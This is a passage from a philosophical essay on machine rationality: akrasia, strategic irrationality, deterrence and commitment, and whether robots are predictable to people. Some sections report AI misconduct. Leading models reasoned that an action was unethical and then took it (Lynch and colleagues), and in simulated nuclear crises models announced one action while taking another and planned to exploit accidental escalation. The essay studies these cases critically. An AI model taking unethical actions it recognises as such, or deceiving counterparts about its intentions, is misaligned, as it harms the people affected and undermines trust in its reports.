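A system whose judgement and action came from partly separate processes would resemble Davidson's divided mind. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli 2026) considers a version of this for belief. An agent is *epistemically akratic* if it believes something while also believing that its evidence doesn't justify it. In Agolli's example, an agent correctly concludes that some software has a security flaw. A reliable checker then warns, mistakenly in this case, that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion.

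Agolli cites evidence that a model's internal states can contain information that its self-assessments don't reflect. In one study, a classifier applied to a model's internal states distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's own assessment scored 0.74. Another study found that the confidence models express in words doesn't guide when they decline to answer, even when the penalty for mistakes is so high that declining is best.

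If such information guided an agent's beliefs but not its self-assessment, removing the conflict could make the agent worse. Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that the checker has warned about, 900 of them badly reasoned and 100 well reasoned. Keeping a well-reasoned conclusion earns one point, keeping a badly reasoned one loses a point, and giving one up scores nothing. An internal signal is present in 95 of the well-reasoned cases and 45 of the badly reasoned ones.

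| What the agent does | Good conclusions kept | Bad conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keeps those with the signal | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| Keeps those with the signal that its self-assessment also approves | 38 | 1 | 37 |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but it can't detect the signal. It rejects 101 of the conclusions the agent keeps, and 57 of those are good. Giving up all 101 would make the agent more coherent but lower its score from 50 to 37. Agolli suggests using the disagreement to decide which conclusions to check before reporting them.

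The argument depends on invented figures, and Agolli says nobody has shown that any current system works this way. The studies measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning behind them was sound. Even if we found two such processes, we would need a reason to treat them as one agent. If the hospital ran one program to steer the robot and another to check its routes, their outputs could conflict without any single agent acting against its own judgement.

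### Which results meet the test?

No result described here meets all four conditions. Schmied and colleagues' result comes closest in the order of events, because their models reached a conclusion and then acted against it in the same reply, but the conclusion may have been only text and not a judgement. Reblitz-Richardson also mentions a 2025 report by Lynch and colleagues, in which leading models acknowledged in their reasoning that an action was unethical and then took it. But a model can judge an action unethical and still judge it best overall, given its goal, in which case taking it would be ruthless rather than weak-willed.

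A better experiment would put the judgement and the action in one conversation. The hospital robot could first say which route is better, all things considered, and then choose one. In trials without temptation, engineers would alter its conclusion and check that its route changed too. They would then add a temptation, such as a reward for speed, and ask for its judgement again just before it set off. If the robot kept saying that the ramp was better but took the lift far more often than in the earlier trials, then noise, a changed prompt and lack of skill would all be poor explanations. It would still be unclear whether the robot's conclusion guided its actions under temptation or had become text with no effect on them.

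## Can it be rational for a machine to act irrationally on purpose?

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that in a conflict, someone can gain from being disposed to act against her interests, even though people who act against their own judgement usually lose by it. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, traces to him the ideas that a threat is more believable if the person making it can limit her own later choices, and that looking unpredictable or even irrational can be an advantage. *Strategic irrationality* means deliberately becoming, or appearing, disposed to act against one's interests because doing so brings a benefit. If a program could do this, it might seem to have the capacity for error that programs lack according to the error argument.

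### The robber and the drug

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) takes his main example from Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Giving in is also risky, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid getting caught. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a while. The robber sees that threats no longer work and that the man couldn't call the police, so the robber has little reason to stay or to hurt anyone. While the drug lasts, though, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beats his children because he loves them.

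Parfit thinks that taking the drug was rational but that burning the manuscripts is irrational. One could object that the burning helps by convincing the robber that the man really is mad. Parfit therefore changes the case so that the robber watches the man take the drug and knows what it does, which means the burning achieves nothing.

Parfit's main opponent, David Gauthier, held that an act can be rational because the plan or disposition behind it is rational. His example in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) is a farmer whose crops will be ready a week before his neighbour's. The neighbour will help him only if she expects help in return, and she can tell whether an assurance is sincere. But the farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once his own harvest is in, he will gain nothing by helping her. If at each moment he does what is best for him from then on, he knows that he won't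 return her help, so he can't sincerely assure her that he will, and he harvests alone.

Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the opportunities it creates. A farmer who keeps such assurances gets help with his harvest and is better off even after giving his labour in return. So it is rational for him to keep his word, although breaking it would be better for him at the time.

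Parfit answers that a useful belief can still be false. If the farmer would benefit from believing that it is rational to return the help, he has a reason to acquire the belief but no evidence that it is true. Parfit credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with a sharper objection to an early version of Gauthier's argument. In that version, Gauthier started from the standard theory that an act is rational if it is best for the agent, and argued that by this standard it is rational to switch to his own theory. But the two theories conflict, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, it can't be used to support Gauthier's.

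By 1994, Gauthier no longer needed that starting point. He argued that truth is an independent standard for beliefs, but that acts have no such standard. On his account, rational acts are just those that the best way of deliberating would select. The dispute is therefore about whether we can judge an act by its own prospects, separately from the plan it belongs to.

The same disagreement divided philosophers who wrote about nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin, 1985) lists Gregory Kavka and David Lewis among those who thought that making a threat and carrying it out raise separate questions. Dworkin agreed with Gauthier that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no further justification. Lewis rejected that view in *Devil's Bargains* (1984), although he agreed with most of what Gauthier had written about deterrence.

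### The toxin puzzle

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a case without an enemy. An eccentric billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention, and if she has it, the money will be in her account in the morning, hours before she is due to drink. She can keep the money even if she changes her mind. The contract rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or agreeing to give all her money to a party she dislikes if she doesn't drink.

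Kavka thinks she can't form the intention just because she would be paid for it. The money is an excellent reason to *intend* to drink, but in his view intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act itself, and tomorrow afternoon she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to.

Parfit's view implies that she should cause herself to have the intention if she can, but that drinking would still be irrational. Since the contract bans the obvious ways of causing it, someone who accepts this view and knows that she is rational will probably miss out on the million. Gauthier thinks she should decide to drink, collect the money and then drink. He points out that if the billionaire allowed it, she would do well to spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube set to release the toxin into her mouth in the morning. Deciding to drink gets her the same money without the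 unpleasant night.

Being tied to a couch differs from making up one's mind because it leaves nothing to choose. A woman who has only made up her mind wakes up rich with a glass in front of her and can still choose whether to drink, but nothing she does can affect the money. Gauthier is right that the ability to form such intentions would be valuable, and that people who accept Parfit's view may lack it. Those who lack it miss out on the money at midnight, but that doesn't give anyone who already has the money a reason to drink.

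The offer is less attractive if the scanner makes mistakes. Wapner (2024) reports that current lie detectors are thought to recognise both true and false statements about 70% to 80% of the time. At 75%, a woman who says she intends to drink has a 75% chance of the million if she is sincere and a 25% chance if she is not, so sincerity is worth half a million dollars on average. If the scanner were no better than chance, she would lose nothing by lying.

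### When does a costly threat deter?

A threat to retaliate resembles the toxin case, except that a threat that works never has to be carried out. Suppose an attacker gains 6 if the defender doesn't retaliate and loses 14 if the defender does. Retaliating leaves the defender 4 worse off and doesn't undo the damage. A defender who considers only future consequences therefore won't retaliate once attacked. The attacker can foresee this, so he attacks.

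Now suppose the defender hands the decision to a machine that answers with probability *q*. The attacker's expected gain is:

6 × (1 − *q*) − 14 × *q* = 6 − 20*q*

This is below zero when *q* is above 0.3, so a machine that answers only four attacks in ten will deter him. If the attacker believes with probability *p* that the commitment is real, and expects no answer otherwise, *q* has to be above 0.3/*p*. When *p* is 0.5, *q* must exceed 0.6. When *p* is 0.3 or less, even a machine that is certain to answer won't deter him.

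The machine may also retaliate against an attack that never happened. Suppose that in one in ten peaceful months it mistakes something harmless for an attack, and then retaliates with the same probability *q*. The defender loses 100 if it hits an innocent neighbour, mostly in lost allies and trade, while it loses 5 from a real attack. False alarms also weaken the deterrent a little, because a neighbour who stays peaceful may still lose 14.

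| | Attacker is sure the commitment is real | Attacker gives it a 0.5 chance |
|---|---|---|
| *q* needed without false alarms | above 0.30 | above 0.60 |
| *q* needed with false alarms | above about 0.32 | above about 0.65 |
| Defender's expected monthly loss from false alarms at that *q* | about 3.2 | about 6.5 |

Without the machine, the defender loses 5 every month. If the attacker is sure that the commitment is real, the machine reduces this loss to a little over 3. If he only half believes it, the machine has to respond so often that the defender loses more from false alarms than it would have lost from the attacks.

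### Is it rational to carry out a threat that failed?

In 1984, Gauthier argued that if it is rational to make a threat, it is rational to carry it out. He withdrew this claim in *Assure and Threaten* because he had decided that threats differ from the farmer's assurance. The farmer who keeps his word is still better off than if he had never given it. But a defender whose threat fails to prevent an attack loses 9 if it retaliates, 5 from the attack and 4 from retaliating, compared with only 5 if it had never made the threat. Gauthier concluded that the defender should not carry out the threat, and that a rational defender who knows this can't sincerely make it.

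A policy of answering attacks can pass Gauthier's test even when a single threat fails it. Suppose a defender loses 5 from each attack and another 4 from answering it, and the policy deters nine attacks out of ten. The defender then loses 9 in total, compared with 50 if there were no policy and all ten attacks occurred. Gauthier therefore allows that it can be rational for a firm to retaliate against a competitor's price cut, even if that retaliation loses money. But he rules out "apocalyptic" threats, which would cost more to carry out than the whole policy had gained. If the defender lost 100 from answering instead of 4, the total loss would be 105, and having no policy would have been better.

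One of Parfit's cases casts doubt on counting past gains in this way. Two men live on a desert island, and the first tries to enslave the second by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The second makes himself ignore all threats, and this disposition once saves his life. Then the first, in a careless moment, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so the second would lose almost nothing by handing it over. If past benefits could justify acting on a disposition, he should still refuse, even though he would die.

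The same problem affects the policy of answering attacks. When the tenth attack comes, the other nine have already been deterred, and answering won't add to that benefit. If answering would deter later attacks, it may be worth 4 for that reason alone, and Parfit could agree. Gauthier's theory makes a difference only when answering brings no further benefit, and answering then seems as hard to defend as refusing the coconut.

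### What a program can commit to

Brams and Kilgour thought that Gauthier's account of deterrence made sense only if an advance commitment guaranteed that the defender would carry out the threat. People find it hard to bind themselves this way, but a program can do it easily. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) that suggest nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people then have less control.

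A program's owner can also show the program to others in advance. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*, in which players choose programs that can read each other's text before acting. Suppose two farmers send out robots that must decide at the same moment whether to help with the other farmer's harvest. A farmer gains 3 if the other's robot helps her and loses 1 if her own robot helps. Whatever the other robot does, each farmer does better if her own robot refuses, so normally neither robot helps and both farmers get 0.

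But each farmer could install a program that helps if the other robot's program is identical to its own, and refuses otherwise. If both farmers do this, both robots help and each farmer gets 2. If one farmer switches to a program that never helps, the programs no longer match, so the other robot refuses too and she gets 0. So neither farmer gains by switching, and neither has to become irrational. The test is fragile, since an extra space in one copy would stop the robots cooperating.

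A defender could similarly publish a program that answers every attack. If the attacker were certain that this program controlled the machine, *p* and *q* would both be 1. But the defender could publish one program and run another, or secretly change it the night before. Reading the published text doesn't remove this doubt, because the attacker also needs evidence that the machine runs it. (Inspectors who test a machine face the same difficulty.)

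Making the program impossible to change would make the threat more convincing to the attacker, but it would also make false alarms more dangerous. If the defender kept a cancel button for false alarms, it could also press the button after a real attack and save the 4. The attacker would know this, so the button would weaken the threat.

### Bluffs, mixed strategies and shortcuts

Someone who only appears to have an irrational disposition is bluffing. Bluffing may be risky or wrong, but it creates no puzzle about rationality, because the bluffer never has to carry out the threat. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Kavka imagined a nation that can't rely on a bluff, because spies or leaks would probably expose it. To deter its enemy, the nation must really intend to retaliate. The puzzle is then whether it can rationally intend something it would have good reason not to do.

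In a *mixed strategy*, an agent chooses at random, with fixed probabilities, so that an opponent can't exploit a pattern. Suppose a robot can guard only one of two storerooms, and a thief can take goods worth 3 from the north room or 1 from the south room, whichever is unguarded. If the robot always guards the north room, the thief can always take 1 from the south. If it guards the north room with probability 0.75, he can expect only 0.75 from either room (0.25 × 3 or 0.75 × 1).

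Against a thief who also mixes in the best way, trying the north room a quarter of the time, the robot does equally well guarding either room. Standing outside the less valuable room may look like a bad choice, but the robot never has to take an option that is worse for it. By contrast, a defender who answers an attack loses 4 and gains nothing.

Other apparently irrational behaviour saves time or helps a system learn. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi call behaviour "rationally irrational" when it breaks the usual assumptions of rationality but is rational in certain conditions. They mention learning programs that take random actions to explore, and strategies that give up some profit to reduce possible losses. They also discuss simple rules of thumb, which can be accurate in some environments and make a machine's decisions easier to explain.

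The hospital robot's quick program is a shortcut of this kind, because it saves time but picks the worse route on some trips. But the robot doesn't take the lift after working out that the ramp is better. The shortcut would be useful even if nobody else knew about it, whereas a commitment to retaliate deters only attackers who have heard of it.

### Unpredictable leaders in simulated nuclear crises

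Payne tested how language models reason about threats by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an action and then chose a real one, which could differ from the one announced. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had decided.

Gemini cited the value of seeming irrational more than the other models did. "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait," it wrote in one game. Its actions matched its announcements about half the time, compared with 72–75% for the other two models. It won only 4 of its 12 games against other models, while Claude won 8. Payne thinks Gemini's erratic behaviour created distrust and worked less well than Claude's approach of keeping its word when the stakes were low and going further than it had announced when they were high.

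These results are weak evidence of deliberate irrationality. The models' instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and known for keeping adversaries guessing, so a model that praised its own unpredictability may have been playing its part. One remark that Payne uses to illustrate Gemini's thinking comes, according to his footnote, from a game between two copies of Claude. Gemini also wrote that it knew when it was performing and when it was calculating coldly, which describes a bluff. The models couldn't bind themselves to any later action, so the games tested reputations rather than commitments.

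The games are more informative about accidents. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably, and that it could exploit that belief. In two other games, the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. A reputation for madness would make such accidents harder to explain, because an opponent who expects wild behaviour has little reason to believe a strike was unintended.

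Threats also usually failed to deter opponents, who reduced their own escalation after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. Threats worked mostly when the side making them had already shown that it would follow through. Payne doesn't claim much statistical confidence because there were only 21 games, and newer models may behave differently.

### An error or a longer plan?

Suppose a defence program calculates that it would benefit from being certain to retaliate when attacked, and rewrites itself to guarantee this. If it raises the score it gives to retaliating, retaliating becomes the best option by its own calculation. It has changed its goals and no longer acts against its judgement. If it instead deletes the option of not retaliating, it has no alternative, like the woman on the couch.

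The program could also keep its calculation unchanged and add a component that answers every attack regardless of the result. After an attack, it would calculate that answering was a waste of 4 and answer anyway. Whether this counts as acting against its own judgement depends on whether it could still have chosen not to answer. Parfit holds that people could have acted otherwise, in the relevant sense, if only their own desires or dispositions stopped them. The code alone doesn't determine whether the new component is one of the program's dispositions or a constraint on it, like a pair of handcuffs. If it is a disposition, the program has acted irrationally even though its code ran perfectly. If it is a constraint, the program has only failed to prevent the response.

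On Gauthier's view, answering can be rational as part of a good policy, so it may not be an error. On Parfit's view, it is irrational. That would count against the claim that a program can fail only by breaking its rules, but only if standards of reason already applied to the program. A mousetrap also carries out a fixed response, but it is neither rational nor irrational, because those standards don't apply to it.

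Even on Parfit's view, the irrational act is a step that the program planned for good reasons. Deliberately carrying out a threat that harms it doesn't show that the program's reasoning can go wrong, just as tripping on purpose to make a child laugh doesn't show that someone is clumsy. The program would more plausibly be making an error if it committed itself to the threat despite clear evidence that the attacker could not learn of the commitment. It would have misunderstood what a threat is for, and so made a mistake in its planning, where it was trying to be rational.

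## Does rationality make a machine predictable to people?

A nurse who meets a robot in a corridor needs to know which way it will turn. One proposal is to make robots rational so that people can predict what they will do. Williams (2016), in *Decision-Theoretic Human-Robot Interaction*, claims that people could always predict a robot if it acted rationally and they knew its preferences. She calls a robot's choices rational if a single order of preference explains them. Such a robot doesn't change its choice when it loses an option it wouldn't have taken. For example, if it takes the ramp when the lift, the ramp and a side corridor are all open, it will still take the ramp when someone closes the side corridor.

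Williams accepts that, in practice, people should expect to predict robots only most of the time, especially where a surprise would be dangerous. Her stronger claim depends on knowing the robot's preferences, but knowing them isn't enough to establish the claim.

### What a prediction needs

Suppose a nurse takes Dennett's intentional stance towards the robot while she waits for a routine delivery. She knows that its designers value a quick trip and that the lift rarely jams, so she expects the robot to come out of the lift.

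The nurse could be wrong about the robot's goals. If someone has marked the delivery as urgent, the robot will avoid the risk of a jam and take the ramp. She could also be wrong about its information. If the lift broke down a minute ago and she knows this but the robot doesn't, it will still go to the lift. And she could overestimate its skill. The quick program from the first section picks the worse route on one trip in ten, so if she always predicted the best route, she would be wrong that often, even if she knew the robot's goals and information.

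Even complete knowledge may not be enough to predict the robot's choice. If the lift jams on exactly one trip in ten, both routes score 90, and a rational robot could take either.

Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, points out that Dennett chose not to define rationality. To predict precisely what a robot will do, an observer who treats it as rational also has to know which actions it can choose from and how it values their results. Without those details, two people could both treat the robot as rational but expect different behavior. One might expect a sensible robot to save time, while the other expects it to avoid crowds.

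### Rational but hard to predict

A machine can be predictable without being rational, as a stopped clock is. Williams notes that engineers have built robots that follow a fixed script because predictable robots are hard to design. People can foresee what these robots will do, but the robots can't adapt when the situation changes.

An amateur playing a strong chess program usually can't predict its next move, but she can be almost certain that it will beat her. If she could always predict its moves, she could play as well as the program by making them herself. She can predict the result because she knows what the program is trying to do and how good it is at doing it. In the same way, a nurse may be able to predict that her medicine will arrive within ten minutes without knowing which route the robot will take. This kind of prediction works only if the robot is skilled enough to overcome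 whatever gets in its way.

A rational agent should sometimes be hard to predict. Suppose a robot can guard only one of two storerooms each night. If it chooses at random, even a thief who knows its goals and its whole strategy can't tell which room it will guard.

Predictability also depends on who is predicting. An engineer who has the language-model robot's program, its input and the starting value for its random numbers could work out which route it will take. The nurse has none of these, so the robot can be predictable to the engineer but not to the nurse, although it is equally rational in both cases.

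### Working out where the robot is going

People often have to reason in the other direction, from a robot's actions to its goal. Suppose a nurse thinks the hospital robot is equally likely to be going to ward A or ward B. At a junction, it turns left, which is the shortest way to ward A but adds 3 metres to a trip to ward B. A right turn would add 3 metres to a trip to ward A.

The nurse doesn't assume that the robot always takes the shortest route, only that longer routes are less likely:

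chance of an action, given the ward ∝ exp(−β × extra metres)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the number β sets how quickly the chance falls with distance. A left turn has a weight of exp(0) = 1 if the robot is going to ward A and exp(−3β) if it is going to ward B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is going to ward A is:

P(ward A | left turn) = 1 / (1 + exp(−3β))

| β | Probability of ward A after a left turn |
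|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.05 |

When β is 1, the robot rarely takes the longer route, so the nurse can be almost sure of its destination after a single turn. When β is 0.1, it often takes the longer route, so the turn is weak evidence. When β is 0, it ignores distance, and the nurse learns nothing from the turn. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) uses a formula like this to model how people interpret a robot's movements, but without a separate β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1.

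The prediction also depends on what the nurse already knows about the robot's habits. If the robot goes to ward B nine times as often as to ward A, a left turn at β = 1 raises the probability of ward A to only about 0.69. Stronger evidence can make up for a low β. If the two wards start out equally likely and β = 0.1, the nurse would need to see the robot take a route 30 metres longer than a trip to ward B requires, instead of 3, to put the probability of ward A at 0.95.

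We can read β as a measure of how rational the robot is only if the robot's aim is to save distance. A robot that aims to avoid crowded corridors would seem to have a low β because it often takes longer routes, even if it served its aim perfectly. The value also depends on the units. A β of 1 per metre is about 0.3 per foot, so we can compare the β of two robots only if we measure distance in the same units for both.

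The last row of the table describes a robot that prefers the longer route. It is irrational judged by distance, but a nurse who knows about this habit can infer its destination as confidently as she could at β = 1. She needs a correct account of how the robot's goals lead to its actions, but the robot doesn't have to act rationally.

### Do people think robots are rational?

Datteri makes a similar point about experiments on the intentional stance. Suppose we think that a robotic vacuum cleaner wants to recharge and believes its docking station is in the kitchen. To predict what it will do, we need a further assumption. We might assume that it will do the most rational thing, or the least rational, or that it follows a fixed rule, such as "if it wants to recharge and believes the station is in a certain room, it turns towards that room". Someone who relies on such a rule ascribes mental states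 to the robot but doesn't need any idea of rationality to predict its behaviour.

The psychologist John Anderson predicted how human memory works by assuming that it is well adapted to its environment, without ascribing desires to it. An observer could predict a robot's behavior in the same way.

According to Datteri, most of the experiments test only whether people ascribe mental states. Wiese and colleagues (2012) studied whether a robot's gaze directs people's attention, and Desideri and colleagues (2021) studied whether people look away from a robot's face while they think. Both effects were stronger in the conditions meant to make people take the intentional stance, where participants saw a human face instead of a robot's or were told that a person controlled the robot. The researchers didn't check what the participants then believed about the robot.

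Chaminade and colleagues (2012) scanned people's brains while they played rock, paper, scissors. The participants thought they were playing against a person, a humanoid robot with a strategy, or a random number generator. Some brain areas responded only to the person, and others responded more to the robot than to the random generator. The scans don't show what the participants expected the robot to do next.

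The most developed questionnaire, by Marchesi and colleagues (2019), contains 34 picture stories about a robot called iCub. In one, iCub leans towards its opponent's cards while the opponent is looking away. Participants move a slider between two descriptions, that iCub was trying to cheat and that it was unbalanced for a moment. Datteri argues that even a sincere answer wouldn't show how the participant connects the wish to cheat with what iCub does. A rational cheat would stop leaning over when the opponent looked back, but a robot that followed a fixed rule might not.

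One could object that someone who describes the lean as an attempt to cheat already sees it as a sensible way to find out the opponent's cards. Attributing mental states would then involve assuming some rationality. Datteri could reply that a fixed rule linking the wish to the movement explains the same picture. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to change the situation and see what people expect.

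In 1995, Gergely and colleagues showed one-year-old children a ball taking a curved path around an obstacle until the children were used to it. The researchers then removed the obstacle. The children were more surprised when the ball took the familiar curved path than when it took a new, straight one. They seem to have expected it to reach its goal efficiently, not just to repeat a movement. Datteri suggests adapting the method to robots, although its definition of rationality covers only taking the shortest path around obstacles. His argument shows that people could separate mental states from rationality, but how often they do so is still unknown.

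### Movements that reveal a goal

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguished two things people may want from a robot's movement. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if it lets an observer work out the goal quickly and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa compare the difference to handwriting. We write more clearly for other people than in a diary, where our friends would expect our usual scrawl.

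Moving predictably can conflict with making the goal clear early when possible goals are close together. If a robot reaches straight for one of two neighbouring bottles, its movement is predictable, but for most of the way it could be reaching for either. If its hand first swings away from the other bottle, the goal is clear sooner, but the path is longer and less predictable.

One measure of predictability is how probable the whole path is, given the goal. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) uses the average log probability per step. The usual measure of legibility is the average probability that an observer gives to the true goal during the movement, with more weight on the early part. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) also uses this measure.

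Suppose a nurse judges at four points along a corridor how likely it is that the robot is going to ward A, and we weight her judgements 4, 3, 2 and 1. (The numbers are invented.)

| Robot's path | Her four judgements | Legibility |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the middle until the junction | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.545 |
| Drifts to the left early | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.875 |

The drifting robot travels further, so it is less rational if distance is all that matters. But if its designers also want people to know where it is going, drifting may be the rational choice.

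Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction on 432 people, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. Some participants imagined the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. People scored higher for identifying the goal correctly and early when they watched the legible paths, averaging 6.75, compared with 5.73 for the direct paths and 2.5 for random guessing. The direct paths matched expectations better for the dot and the human arm, but not for HERB.

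To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, and got five different answers. One person thought its large hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. They may all have assumed that HERB would act sensibly, but they disagreed about what was sensible for a robot with its body.

Exaggerating a robot's movement helps people recognize its goal, but only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found that beyond that point, people became confused and less confident that they knew the goal. They may start to think that the robot is broken or doing something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far the robot may depart from the expected path.

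### Can people foresee where AI will fail?

To predict whether a machine will succeed, people need to judge its skill, and they often do so by asking what a person would find difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied this habit using 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and people solved 67%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the others. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on those problems, although their forecasts for it fell about half as steeply with difficulty as their forecasts for a person.

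In another experiment, participants repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw whether their choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers, 55% of participants settled on this policy, compared with 73% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, but the result suggests that making a machine seem human can make it harder to predict.

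Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found that how much people would pay to use an AI tool did not depend significantly on whether its errors were on easy or hard tasks, although they had expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more. Their 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool to earn 50 cents. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five.

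Bids measure how much people rely on a tool, not how accurately they predict its behavior. But Anthis and colleagues suggest that participants may have quickly learned to predict either pattern of error, because both were easy to notice. People also know exactly what to expect from a calculator, even though it is very unlike a person.

The errors of language models are often harder to learn. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a small change in wording or format can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake. Suppose a model always answers correctly in one format and never in another, and nine in ten questions use the first format. Its average accuracy is 90%, but a user who knows only the average will wrongly trust it on every question in the second format. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people's intuitions mislead them because AI systems lack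 some of the processes behind human performance, such as noticing repeated failures and trying something else.

Direct evidence on people's forecasts is also discouraging, though much of it concerns older models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a finding by Carlini that people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance. It cites another study in which people's predictions became less reliable as models became more capable. It also describes research in which a smaller language model learned to predict a larger one's success on individual questions. A model's failures may therefore follow a pattern that another program can learn even when people can't see it.

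Asking a model to predict whether it will succeed helps only a little. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chances on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve, but all were overconfident. The models had to give their estimates without reasoning first, because otherwise they might have solved the task before answering.

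### Do machines expect too much of people?

A robot among people also has to predict them, and it can go wrong by assuming that they are rational. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' predictions with a large set of real human decisions. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, predicted more rational choices than people made. People also expect others to be more rational than they are.

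If the hospital robot made this mistake, it could overestimate the probability that a nurse was going to a particular ward. Suppose she turns left at the same junction. If the robot assumes her β is 1, it will calculate a 95% probability that she is going to ward A. If her β is really 0.1, perhaps because she often stops to talk to colleagues, the probability should be only 57%. A robot that plans its path around the 95% figure may get in her way.

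A guessing game shows why good predictions sometimes have to allow for other people's limits. Each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone guessed at random, the average would be about 50, so a clever player would choose 33. If everyone chose 33, the best choice would be 22, and so on down to 0. *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which people chose 36.73 on average, while five language models' averages ranged from 2.80 to 22.24.

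Two-thirds of 36.73 is about 24.5, so against those people a player who chose 22 would have done much better than one who chose 3, although 3 is closer to what perfectly rational players would all choose. The study recorded what the models chose but not what they expected of people, so it can't show that their low numbers came from the error that Liu and colleagues found. People may also expect language models to play rationally and cooperatively, which is the main finding of *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025).

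### Can we predict every program from its code?

An engineer can read a robot's program, but no general procedure can predict what the robot will do for every such program. Suppose a program called the Forecaster could read any robot's program and always predict correctly whether the robot would turn left. An engineer could then write a robot program that ran the Forecaster on its own text and did the opposite of the prediction. The Forecaster would be wrong about that robot, so a forecaster that is always right can't exist.

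This argument is close to Turing's work on the limits of computation. The logician Henry Rice later extended the result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none have. The limit applies whether or not a program is rational.

It also doesn't prevent anyone from proving things about a particular program. The planner compares two numbers and picks the higher one, so we can prove that it always reaches a decision. If the last step of its program replaces any speed above 1 metre per second with exactly 1, we can prove that it never orders the motors to go faster, whatever the rest of the program does. Engineers can prove such facts without being able to predict each action, so the nurse in the corridor would know the highest speed the robot's program can order, even though she might not know which way the robot will turn.

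## What must be assured before such a machine acts among people?

Proving that the hospital robot never orders a speed above 1 metre per second doesn't show that it is safe, because it could still knock over a frail patient at that speed or bring her the wrong medicine. The hospital's managers need good grounds for thinking that such accidents will be rare before they let it onto the wards. They can't wait for philosophers to agree on whether the robot is a rational agent, but the answer could affect what evidence they should look for.

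### An assurance case for the hospital robot

Engineers set out such grounds in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Many industries call this a safety case, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use much the same definition. A short case for the robot might look like this:

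| Part of the case | Hospital robot |
|---|---|
| Claim | It seriously injures someone on fewer than one in a million deliveries |
| Setting | Two floors of one hospital, with level corridors, normal lighting, and patients and visitors of all ages |
| Argument | It could injure people by hitting them, entering a sealed room or delivering the wrong medicine, and safeguards make each of these rare enough |
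| Evidence | Proof of the speed limit, braking tests, tests of the wristband check, records of trial deliveries |
| Remaining doubt | The sensors may miss glass doors or a child on the floor, and the list of dangers may be incomplete |

At 200 deliveries a day, a rate of one serious injury per million deliveries means about one every 14 years. To judge whether that is acceptable, the managers might compare the robot with the porters who carry medicine now.

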